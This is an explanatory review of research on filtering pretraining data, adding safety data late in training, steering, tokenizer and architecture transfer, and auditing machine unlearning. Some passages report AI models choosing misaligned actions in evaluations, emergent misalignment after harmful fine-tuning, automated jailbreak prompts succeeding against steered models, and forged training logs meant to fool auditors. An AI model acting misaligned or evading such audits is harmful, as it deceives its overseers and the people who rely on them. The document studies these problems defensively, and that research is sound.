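To train their filtered models, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove almost all discussion of AI, both favourable and unfavourable. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeats of retained ones. Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate by about 14 points. After post-training, the advantage shrank to 4 points without a system prompt and nearly 10 points with a system prompt that only identified the model as an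 AI assistant.

The final-stage model did much better than the filtered one, with a rate of 15.2% against 30.8%, even though it had trained on all the unfavourable text. A filtered model has few examples of any kind to follow when it faces a high-stakes choice. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it.

For a developer who already has an unfiltered model, the more useful comparison is between the two models that went through the final stage, one starting from unfiltered weights and the other from a new run on filtered data. Without a system prompt, the retrained model did better, at 11.9% against 15.2%. It did worse with the prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, at 12.4% against 9.4%, and the models differed by less than a point with two other prompts. Retraining on filtered data therefore brought no consistent improvement once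 both models had trained on the good examples.

The experiment did not include a model trained first on unfiltered data and then on filtered data without added examples. Its results therefore support adding good examples late, but they don't show whether removing bad ones late would help. In the earlier tests, continued training on non-toxic text brought only a partial improvement.

A full run in this study, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU hours, which Tice and colleagues price at $35,000. If cost scales with tokens, the final stage would cost less than $100. Generating a billion synthetic tokens cost about $500, so writing the examples probably cost more than training on them.

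General ability fell somewhat, with the average over seven tests dropping from 49% for the unfiltered model to 47% with either late schedule and 45% with examples throughout. On MMLU, both late schedules on unfiltered data lowered the score from 53% to 47%, though the paper describes the MMLU scores as largely consistent. That drop is far larger than the 1.6 points that chance would plausibly produce in the earlier seed experiment, although post-training may add more variation. The filtered model with the same final stage scored 52%, so the loss may be avoidable.

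The examples also have to be specific. In a separate midtraining test on filtered data, Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kindly AI characters. The stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because much of each story concerned plot and scenery. The evaluation questions are also simple, and a model that picks the better of two described actions might still behave differently during a long task with tools.

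### When unwanted text helps

Filtering can make later correction harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. Adding more posts made the base models more toxic, but several methods of reducing toxicity then worked better on them.

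Steering had the largest effect of the methods. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from non-toxic text. While the model wrote, they shifted its activity along that direction, away from toxicity. They did this in 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text.

Steering does little harm if the direction for toxicity differs from the directions for other concepts. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

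E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a vector of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to every other. At 0.8, moving one unit away from toxicity also moves the model 0.8 units along some other concept's direction, which may damage unrelated abilities. In a toy network with more patterns to represent than dimensions to represent them in, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

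The larger models showed signs of the same effect. A simple classifier using the activity of individual attention heads recognised toxic text more accurately in the model whose training data was 25% forum posts. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but more heads were very accurate, and steering uses those heads.

The table gives average toxicity scores, out of 100, for the models' responses to prompts about minority groups from the ToxiGen collection.

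| Method | Clean data | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The advantage was large for steering and DPO but under two points for instruction tuning. Strong steering also damaged the model trained on forum posts, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still gave that model a lower toxicity score than strong steering gave the clean model, so it is the better tradeoff. Steering worked less well when forum posts exceeded 10% of the data.

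Leaving abusive text in the training data may therefore make a model's conduct easier to correct later, which weakens the case for retraining from scratch. The evidence comes from small models and two extreme sources, and it concerns tone rather than dangerous facts, which developers filter out to keep the model from learning them. The correction can also be reversed. When Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that would produce harmful answers, about 80% of attempts succeeded against both models without steering. With strong steering, the rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the unfiltered model, but with only 200 prompts, chance could explain that gap.

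Tice and colleagues saw something similar with documents about badly behaved AI. After post-training, the model that trained on them throughout had a misalignment rate of 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model. When the model trained on the same kind of documents in the final stage, the rate was still 45.7%. Early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, but late exposure left the model worse, which is a reason to check the last data most carefully.

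### Filtering, rewriting and refusal together

Developers can change how harmful text is presented instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with three such changes. A language model rewrote harmful web pages to explain their context and risks, producing about 100 billion tokens. In one example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, or articles that draw a moral lesson. The researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that the model trained on them would learn to predict the tag when text became dangerous.

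Maini and colleagues report that their models produced harmful answers to 8.4% of attacks, down from 38.8%, with no loss on general tests but a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the overall figure doesn't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of the new data. Separating the two requires adding the same data at different points in training.

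### What the timing study measured

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received them. Before the switch, each model trained only on text that had passed the safety filter, so the fourth model shows the effect of filtering alone.

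The best time to start the safety data depended on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. In standard top-k decoding, the software picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, ten in this study. With this method, base models were safest when the safety data began after 20% or 60% of training, and the purely filtered model was the least safe. The same broad pattern held after instruction tuning.

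The alternative, SafeBeam, uses the harm tag. It extends ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half where the tag is most likely to come next. It therefore works only if the model reliably predicts the tag when text is becoming harmful. Models trained with the tag from the start had the most time to learn that link and were the safest under SafeBeam. A simple classifier also separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly when it used those models' internal activity.

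Standard decoding doesn't use the tag's probability, so it gains less from this long training. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may benefit from learning general language first, and that safety examples introduced too early may teach it only superficial rules. One result complicates the simple rule about SafeBeam. Even with SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted automatically optimised attack prompts better than the one that started at 0%.

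The four models differed little in general ability. Their averages on seven tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained with safety data from the start scored highest. The models with early safety data also answered slightly more harmless requests under standard decoding.

These experiments don't test whether safety data can repair an unfiltered model. The models had trained only on safe text before the safety data was added, so they had no harmful web pages to unlearn, as a finished, unfiltered model would. Even when the safety data was added 60% of the way through training, 240 billion tokens remained, too many for a brief update.

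The models also trained on different amounts of safety data. Those that switched to the modified mixture 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training used it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens respectively. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't always produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But there might still be a best amount of safety data rather than a best time to introduce it. Training models on equal amounts at different times would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Replacing the safe first phase with unfiltered text would make the experiment relevant to repairing models already trained on such text.

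### How well late changes survive

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken good conduct, as it did in the earlier experiment with medical examples. Sam and colleagues tested this by training their instruction-tuned models for one pass over a set of school mathematics problems. Under SafeBeam, using safety data from the start still worked best. Under standard decoding, the most robust model had started on safety data early, at about 20% according to the main text and at either 0% or 20% according to a caption. In the base models, starting at 60% had looked as good as starting at 20%, so the later start seems to have lost more of its benefit after fine-tuning.

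The post-training results of Tice and colleagues also support this, since the final-stage model lost most of its initial lead. But after about four billion tokens of instruction tuning and then DPO, it finished close to the model with examples throughout. A late change can therefore leave a large improvement even if it fades faster than an early one.

Tice and colleagues also continued training post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. The researchers say this held across the different pretraining mixtures, but they don't discuss the late-insertion models separately.

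Harmful fine-tuning gave different results. The researchers fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed it, including the filtered one and the one with good examples throughout. Neither filtering from the start nor adding good examples consistently reduced it. The researchers didn't run this test on models with late insertion, but retraining from scratch hadn't produced a reliably resistant model for those models to match.

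Late changes therefore best suit a company that controls its weights and later fine-tuning, and can show the model specific examples of the behaviour it wants. It can repeat the final stage after a major update if conduct has slipped. Someone who releases the weights publicly can't stop others from fine-tuning them or running the model without steering or SafeBeam.

Methods that depend on a learned tag may need to start earlier in training, even inside a company. Maini and colleagues found that when a model learned to link harmful content with a tag only during fine-tuning, the link was brittle and failed after further fine-tuning on harmless data. A developer who plans to use such a tag therefore has a reason to include it in the next full pretraining run, but can train its existing model on examples of good behaviour.

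## Does a new tokenizer or architecture require retraining from scratch?

A new tokenizer or architecture doesn't usually require retraining from scratch, and filtering a dataset doesn't by itself require a new tokenizer. A developer who replaces the tokenizer can keep most of the model's weights. In published tests, models recovered most or all of their ability after 1 billion to 50 billion tokens of further training. Developers can also add layers and experts to a trained model. But a developer who reuses the old weights also keeps whatever those weights encode from the removed data.

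### Why a model is tied to its tokenizer

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary lists every token the model can read or write. Before training, most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

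Two tokenizers might cut the sentence "Virology grew in 2022" like this:

- Old: Vir | ology | grew | in | 2022
- New: Virology | grew | in | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2

The new tokenizer has a token for the whole first word but splits numbers into digits. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) explain in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* that if 2022 is a single token, the model must learn arithmetic for that token separately, whereas digits let it learn general rules.

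The model receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, which it uses to look up the token's embedding, a vector of learned weights, in a table. At the output, a second table holds another vector for each token. The model scores token t as the next token by computing the dot product w_t · h, where w_t is the token's output vector and h is the network's final activation vector. In a new vocabulary, number 5,000 may stand for a different string, so a model that kept the old tables would produce nonsense.

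The layers in between contain no token numbers, and their weights still fit. But they have adapted to the old tokens, for instance by learning to combine "Vir" and "ology" into one idea. A model can also learn patterns in how the tokenizer splits text, and these change with the tokenizer. For example, if a vocabulary has a token for "World", a text that reaches the model as "Hello" and "Worl" can't continue with a "d", because the tokenizer would have used the longer token.

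### How much of the model depends on the vocabulary

With V tokens in the vocabulary and d numbers in each vector, the two tables contain 2Vd weights, or Vd in models that use one table for both purposes. For a model like Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the total is

2 × 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 262 million,

or about 4% of the model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000, which brings the tables of its 8-billion-parameter version to about 1.05 billion weights, or 13%.

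Embedding tables make up a much larger share of small models, because they shrink more slowly than the rest of the network. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, embeddings account for 170 million of the 270 million parameters (63%), according to *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads raw bytes needs only 256 basic tokens, so its tables would take up about 0.03% of its weights.

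In these two larger models, a new tokenizer would directly invalidate only about 4% to 13% of the weights, while retraining from scratch would discard all of them.

### Moving the old weights to a new vocabulary

The simplest widely used method, fast vocabulary transfer, fills the new tables from the old ones:

1. Copy the vectors of tokens that appear in both vocabularies, such as "grew" and "in".
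2. Cut each remaining new token with the old tokenizer and average the vectors of its pieces. The vector for "Virology" becomes ½(e_Vir + e_ology), where e is a token's old vector.
3. Drop the vectors of tokens that the new vocabulary lacks, such as "2022".
4. Continue training the whole model on text cut by the new tokenizer.

The average doesn't depend on the order of the pieces, so it is only a rough starting point that step 4 has to correct.

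Dagan and colleagues tested how much further training that takes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of mostly general text, then trained it on 500 billion tokens of code, with either its old tokenizer or a new one. They also trained a model from random weights on the same code with the new tokenizer. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the problems in two programming test sets, HumanEval and MBPP. All the new-tokenizer rows use the same 32,000-token vocabulary.

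| Starting weights | Tokenizer | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Old | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| General model | New | 20.5 | 27.2 |
| General model, without steps 1 and 2 | New | 18.4 | 25.0 |
| Random | New | 17.8 | 25.2 |

Changing the tokenizer barely reduced performance, while discarding the old weights reduced it by 2 to 3 points. The reused model had an advantage over the one started from random weights because it had trained on a trillion more tokens, but any developer with a finished model has the same kind of advantage.

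The third row shows that a bad start for the new tables, a small share of the weights, can lose much of the benefit of reusing the rest. When the researchers skipped the transfer of old vectors, the reused model finished close to the one trained from random weights, even after 500 billion tokens. The old weights still helped somewhat. With 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the model trained from random weights solved 54.6%, the reused model without the transfer solved 58.6%, and the reused model with it solved 65.3%.

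Dagan and colleagues repeated the switch with runs of 5, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 billion tokens to find the minimum amount of training needed. After 5 billion tokens, one of the two new tokenizers was far behind the old one. By 50 billion, the difference had almost disappeared. That is 5% of the tokens in the model's original training, so recovery took much less training than starting again, though far more than ordinary fine-tuning.

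The threshold is specific to one model size and to programming. According to the paper's compression figures, the new tokenizers also packed 16% to 23% more code into each token, so the switched models were trained on more code in the same number of tokens. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter models only for the full 500 billion tokens. Three versions of Llama 2 with new tokenizers scored 30.4% to 31.2% on HumanEval, compared with 32.1% for Code Llama, which kept the old tokenizer. On MBPP they scored 41.4% to 42.6%, compared with 41.9% for Code Llama.

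### Predicting the new embeddings

Better initial embeddings shorten the recovery. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024) replaced the averaging with a hypernetwork, a small neural network that outputs weights for another network. For each new token, the hypernetwork takes the old embeddings of the pieces that spell the token and predicts one input vector and one output vector.

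To train the hypernetwork, they repeatedly built a random tokenizer from common strings in a sample of text, adding noise so that the tokenizers varied. The hypernetwork predicted the whole embedding table for each tokenizer. The researchers put that table into the language model, measured the model's ordinary loss on text split by that tokenizer, and adjusted only the hypernetwork. After training on many random tokenizers, the hypernetwork could produce embeddings for a new one. "Zero-shot" means that the language model then needs no training on the new tokenizer.

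The table gives average scores for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The English tests used GPT-2's tokenizer, and the programming tests used one designed for code. "Averaged" refers to the best earlier method tested, which copies shared tokens and builds each of the others from a weighted average of similar ones.

| Tokenizer and embeddings | Further training | English | Programming |
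|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Original | 0.8 billion tokens | 76.8 | 26.7 |
| New, averaged | None | 55.6 | 13.3 |
| New, averaged | 0.8 billion tokens | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| New, predicted | None | 73.0 | 23.2 |
| New, predicted | 0.8 billion tokens | 74.9 | 27.6 |

With predicted embeddings and under a billion tokens of training, the model came within 2 points of the original in English. In programming, it beat the model that kept its original tokenizer and was trained for just as long. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the transferred model scored 54.4%, while the model that kept its tokenizer and had the same further training scored 57.8%. Without further training, replacing the tokenizer with a Russian one lowered the score on a Russian translation of MMLU from 49.9% to 35.1%.

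The zero-shot method also requires training a hypernetwork up front. The published settings imply that, after a short warm-up that didn't involve the language model, about 3.1 billion tokens had to pass through the language model for this training. That is reasonable for a developer who expects to try several tokenizers, because the same hypernetwork serves them all. It also works on fine-tuned versions of the model. Minixhofer and colleagues applied the hypernetwork trained for the base model to an instruction-tuned Mistral, whose score for conversation fell from 7.33 to 6.56 out of 10. When they trained the base model further and transferred the changes to the tuned one, the best score was 6.82. Developers therefore don't necessarily have to repeat post-training when they replace a tokenizer, though this model lost some of its benefit.

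### Using the old model as a teacher

Distillation is another way to recover performance. The old model is the teacher, a copy with the new tokenizer is the student, and training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. The usual form of distillation compares the probabilities of individual tokens, which is impossible when the two models use different tokens.

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares stretches of text instead. The software cuts the same text with both tokenizers and finds where their boundaries coincide. In the virology sentence, "Vir" and "ology" together line up with "Virology". If the old model gives "Vir" a probability of 0.1 and then "ology" 0.8, the whole word has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and training moves the new token's probability towards 0.08. For the year, training compares the probability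 of one old token with the product of the probabilities of four new ones.

For each stretch of text, the objective distinguishes only between that continuation and any other, because there are too many possible continuations of several tokens to list. This provides less information than ordinary distillation, and the researchers sometimes also trained the two models' internal activity to match.

They tested the method on instruction-tuned models, using roughly 0.6 billion tokens of training. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 59.3 on seven tests with its own tokenizer. After moving to the tokenizer of Qwen2, a Chinese model family, it averaged 55.7 with ordinary further training and 58.6 with distillation. Adding ordinary training to the distillation lowered the average to 58.0. The researchers suggest that distillation alone better preserves the original model's behaviour. The largest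 loss was on Chinese exam questions, where the score fell from 40.2 to 33.3.

Moving a model to bytes is harder because the text becomes several times longer and each unit carries less meaning. In the same experiments, Llama 3.2 reached only 53.5 on bytes, about 6 points below its original score. Its score for following precise instructions fell most, from 76.6 to between 49 and 61 depending on the method. To close the gap, the researchers proposed adding layers and merging neighbouring bytes inside the network.

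Later work suggests that changing the architecture along with the tokenizer can largely solve the problem. *Bolmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, describes byte-level models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, converted from trained models that used ordinary tokens. Ai2 designed the architecture for the conversion and reports that the converted models match or surpass the best comparable models with ordinary tokens, at nearly the same speed. After converting a base model, Ai2 could also convert its post-trained versions without further training. Ai2 is judging its own models, but the result is far from the earlier 6-point loss and shows that even a switch to bytes, the smallest text units, needn't start from random weights.

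### Separating the vocabulary from the data

Developers usually change a tokenizer because they are also changing the data, for example to adapt an English model to another language. A better score can then come from the new vocabulary, the new text or the amount of training, and many comparisons do not separate these effects.

In one of the cleaner tests, *ChocoLlama* (Meeus, Rathé and colleagues, 2024) continued training Llama 2 on 104 gigabytes of Dutch text, once with its original tokenizer and once with a new Dutch one. The new tokenizer cut the text into 22.6 billion tokens instead of 32 billion, which shortened the run from 18.4 days to 13.1. At first, the model with the new tokenizer was much worse at predicting Dutch. By the end of the run it had caught up, and after instruction tuning it did better than the other model on both sets of Dutch tests.

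The starting model and the text were the same, so the difference comes from the change of tokenizer. But better splitting of text into tokens doesn't explain all of it. The new vocabulary was also larger, with 50,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The researchers trained the vocabulary tables in full but only small additions to the other layers, so the model with the new tokenizer had about 50% more trainable weights.

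A less drastic option is to keep the old vocabulary and add tokens for the new language. The common method is to train a separate tokenizer and append whatever tokens the old one lacks, but some of these are unreachable, meaning the extended tokenizer can never produce them. Purason and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that builds "information" from "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" has no effect, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and reaches "inform" first. When they added 32,000 tokens with the common method, 8% to 10% were unreachable, depending on the base tokenizer. Their method continues the BPE merging from where the old tokenizer stopped, and all the tokens it added were reachable.

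They then replaced 16,000 little-used tokens in Llama 3.2 with Estonian ones and continued training it on an equal mix of Estonian and English. The new tokenizer encoded the same text in 5.3 billion tokens instead of 7.2 billion, and training took 26% less time. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as with its old tokenizer. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on translation into Estonian and on Estonian reading comprehension, where it scored 48.7% instead of 52.9%, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. The 26% saving is relative to continued training with the old tokenizer, so it is in addition to any time saved by not retraining from scratch.

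For *PLLuM*, a family of Polish language models, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) built a Polish tokenizer and trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on their whole corpus of about 180 billion tokens. The tokenizer used 2.19 tokens per Polish word, compared with 3.14 for Mistral's. The model wrote grammatical Polish but often made things up, and other models of similar size clearly outperformed it. The team switched to continued training of existing models, which worked better.

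They blame the shortage of text, since English-centred models of that size usually train on trillions of tokens. That explanation is convincing, so the result is not evidence against the Polish vocabulary. The project's test of vocabulary extension is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A version of Llama 3.1 with added Polish tokens did worse than versions with the original vocabulary, but it had trained on at most 10 billion tokens of Polish, while the others had trained on the whole corpus. Kocoń and colleagues ran out of time to train the extended model on the rest.

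The best-known result in favour of retraining from scratch comes from PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model that Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) described in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. They built its vocabulary from the abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and trained it from random weights on those abstracts alone. It did better on a range of biomedical tasks than models that started from BERT, an early general-purpose language model from Google, and kept BERT's general vocabulary.

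The amounts of training text explain some of the conflict between the two results. The PubMed abstracts came to roughly 3 billion words, about as many as BERT itself had trained on, so PubMedBERT lost little by starting from scratch. The Polish model gave up trillions of tokens of earlier training to gain a better vocabulary. PubMedBERT also changed the vocabulary and the starting weights together. It was not compared with a model that started from BERT's weights, received the medical vocabulary by one of the transfer methods and then trained on the same abstracts. Dagan and colleagues did test that combination for code, and the transferred model beat the one trained from scratch.

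### Does a filter call for a new tokenizer?

Filtering removes documents but doesn't change how the existing tokenizer splits the remaining ones. O'Brien and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all their models, whether trained on filtered or unfiltered data. This made their comparison cleaner, since any difference between the models came from the training data.

A tokenizer fitted to unfiltered text can still cause a minor fault in a model retrained on filtered text. Suppose the old data mentioned a pathogen so often that its name became a single token, and the filter then removes nearly every document that contains it. During retraining, the token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in a batch, so it stays close to its random starting values, apart from weight decay. Its output vector does change. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss for that vector is

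(p_t − y_t) h

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, and y_t is 1 if t really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears, y_t is always 0, and training only ever lowers its score. If a user later types the name, the model receives a nearly random vector in place of a word.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents methods for detecting such under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens. Unlike the unreachable tokens in the Estonian study, which the tokenizer can never produce, an under-trained token appears whenever someone types the right string, so it can make a model behave oddly.

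Filtering out one dangerous topic probably creates few under-trained tokens. BPE creates tokens for strings that are frequent across the whole dataset, and it usually splits specialised terms into general pieces that also appear in other text. Token removal of the kind Rathi and Radford tested might create more under-trained tokens, because it removes medical words wherever they occur. The risk would be greatest if a developer removed an entire language.

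A developer can easily count how often each token occurs in the retained data and delete the rare ones before training, so that the tokenizer spells those strings with smaller, better-trained tokens. Deleting tokens by frequency alone can break the chain of merges that produces other tokens, so Purason and colleagues remove only tokens that no longer form part of a larger one. They deleted 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in a finished Llama 3.1 model without a noticeable loss on Estonian and English tasks. Pruning unused tokens is therefore safe enough to do without retraining.

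Continued training starts from a model that has already learned good vectors for the removed topic's tokens, and the input embeddings hardly change if those tokens stop appearing in the data. Deleting the tokens wouldn't remove the knowledge either, because most of it is probably in the other layers and the model could still process the topic's name as smaller tokens.

### A new tokenizer is not a fresh start

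The transfer experiments suggest that changing the tokenizer along with the filter would not clear out the removed knowledge. The methods are designed to preserve what the old model knows, and distillation would reach its minimum loss only when the new model gave every stretch of text the same probability as the old one, including text on the removed topic. In the programming tests, the old weights still gave an advantage after 500 billion tokens with a new tokenizer.

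Tests of dangerous knowledge could be misleading right after a tokenizer switch. Without further training, the averaged embeddings lowered Mistral's MMLU score from 59.6% to 38.8%, and training on 0.8 billion tokens of instruction examples and code raised it to 48.9%. The same training slightly lowered the score of the version with the original tokenizer, so it probably didn't reteach the subjects that MMLU covers. More likely, the poor embeddings had blocked access to knowledge that remained in the other weights. A score on weapons-related biology would probably drop and recover in the same way. None of these studies tested whether the switch removed knowledge, so anyone relying on a tokenizer change to remove it would need to let the model recover first and then test it for relearning.

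### The tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with an updated tokenizer, which it said splits the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found that it produced 1.46 times as many tokens as the Opus 4.6 tokenizer for a long set of written instructions and 1.08 times as many for a 30-page document. As far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer.

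The new tokenizer alone doesn't show whether Anthropic pretrained a new model. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that it had, and Willison does not claim that it did. A new pretraining run would be a natural occasion to change the tokenizer, but the experiments above show that a company could also have transferred an existing model to a new tokenizer.

The announcement also doesn't explain what the extra tokens are for. Most of the developers above wanted fewer tokens, because each one takes time and money to process. Dagan and colleagues point out that more tokens could help, because the model performs a full pass of computation for every token and so does more computation on the same text. Anthropic may have had this in mind, but that is a guess.

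The same announcement says that Anthropic experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities. It doesn't say whether this involved filtering the pretraining data, a later stage of training or something else, so outsiders can't use Opus 4.7 as evidence for or against needing a new training run to remove a capability.

### Adding layers, experts and width

Changing the architecture can disrupt a model less than changing the tokenizer, because some architecture changes leave its output unchanged. The developer then starts from a larger model that has all the old abilities and trains it to use the new parts.

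Extra layers are the easiest case. In most language models, each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

h_new = h + f(h)

If the last set of weights inside f starts at zero, f(h) is zero and the new layer passes its input on unchanged. The layer can still learn, because the gradient for those weights depends on their inputs, which aren't zero.

Experts are parallel copies of a part of the network. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of them and adds up their outputs, weighted by shares g₁, g₂ and so on. To convert an ordinary model, the developer copies the existing part several times. If every expert computes the same f and the shares add up to 1, the result is

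g₁f(h) + g₂f(h) + … = f(h)

so the model again behaves as before. The copies drift apart during training because they receive different tokens.

A developer can also widen a layer by duplicating a unit and halving each copy's outgoing weights, so that their combined contribution stays the same. The developer then has to add a little noise, because otherwise the two copies would receive identical updates and remain duplicates.

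An enlarged model that starts with the same outputs as the old one may still end up worse than a model trained from scratch at the larger size. It may have the same loss of plasticity as other models that start from trained weights, and the model trained from scratch might use the extra capacity better. Enlarging a model also doesn't help with filtering, because the identical outputs show that it retains everything the old model learned, including anything learned from the data the filter would remove.

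Some changes leave few weights to copy. If a developer replaces attention, the mechanism through which one token draws on others, with a different kind of computation, the attention weights may have no counterpart in the new design. The embeddings and the parts that process each token separately can still be copied if their dimensions match. If the width also changes, in a way that doesn't simply duplicate or extend the old units, there may be no weights worth keeping. Even then, the developer can use the old model as a teacher to transfer its behaviour without its weights. A complete break with the old model requires starting from random weights and training on text that the old model neither wrote nor scored. A developer would choose that for reasons other than the tokenizer or the architecture.

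## When must a model never have seen the removed data?

A model must never have seen the removed data when other people rely on a claim about what it was trained on. The main cases are an order from a regulator, research that would be spoiled if the model knew about later events, and a promise to train only on openly licensed text. Continuing to train a model that has already learned from the removed data can't make such a claim true, however well the resulting model scores. A safety team rarely needs the claim for its own sake, because it cares about what the model knows and does.

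### Why weights can't prove that data went unused

An outside expert who receives only the finished weights can't tell for certain which documents produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that certainty is impossible in principle, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Each training step averages the corrections from all the examples in a batch, and many different batches have the same average. Suppose four documents would correct a certain weight by 5, 1, 2 and 4. A batch of the first two gives an average correction of 3, and so does a batch of the last two. If the first document's author withdraws it, the developer can claim that the step used the last two, since the weight would be the same in either case.

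Real models have far more weights, so an exact match is hard to find, but large batches make close matches common. If b is the batch size, σ² the total variance of the updates from single examples and ε a tolerance, the probability that a batch's update lies further than ε from the mean update is at most

σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Large batches from the same source therefore change the weights in nearly the same way, so one can replace another.

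A training log doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer who holds the genuine log can rewrite it. The log lists the checkpoints and the batch that led from each one to the next, so that an auditor can repeat a step and compare the result. Thudi and colleagues tried replacing batches in the log of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For steps that had used an unwanted example, they tested many replacement batches and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded weights. The result could come within 0.0001 of those weights, or about 0.000001 with large enough batches. They conclude that a claim to have removed data must be supported by a procedure open to outside audit, never by the weights alone.

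Later work suggests that auditors can detect these forgeries. Repeating a genuine training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, because computers round their sums and the order of addition varies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this natural error for several kinds of network in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Existing forgeries produced much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who allows only the natural error would reject them.

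*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why successful forgeries should be rare. It sets an upper bound of ε^((d−r)/2) on the volume of possible data that could imitate a step to within ε, where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on how the update varies with the data. If d − r is 10, a tolerance ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of 100,000. But rarity alone doesn't protect an auditor, because a forger deliberately searches for data that works.

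The log also has to start from random weights, as Suliman and colleagues note. A log that starts from the old model shows only what happened afterwards, so ordinary continued training cannot meet this requirement. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so an auditor would probably check a random sample of steps. A filter that removes 8% of the documents affects nearly every large batch, so a few checks should expose a false log. But if a single document were used in only one of the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run, 300 random checks would miss it 99.8% of the time. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes stronger evidence, a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method of showing that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data. The design includes defences against two known ways of forging batches.

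### Removing documents or removing a concept

Researchers disagree about what to call the removal of data from a trained model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods whose result matches a model retrained without the specified data, and to use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. They accept the awkward consequence that unlearning can require removing skills users value. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and it becomes better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to unlearn that dataset, the model must lose whatever mathematical skill a retrained model would lack, not just refuse the questions in the dataset.

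Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the word a different meaning. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept that the examples illustrate. If F is the list of examples and F_full is every example of the concept in the dataset D, the two aims have different targets:

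untraining: a model trained on D \ F

unlearning: a model trained on D \ F_full

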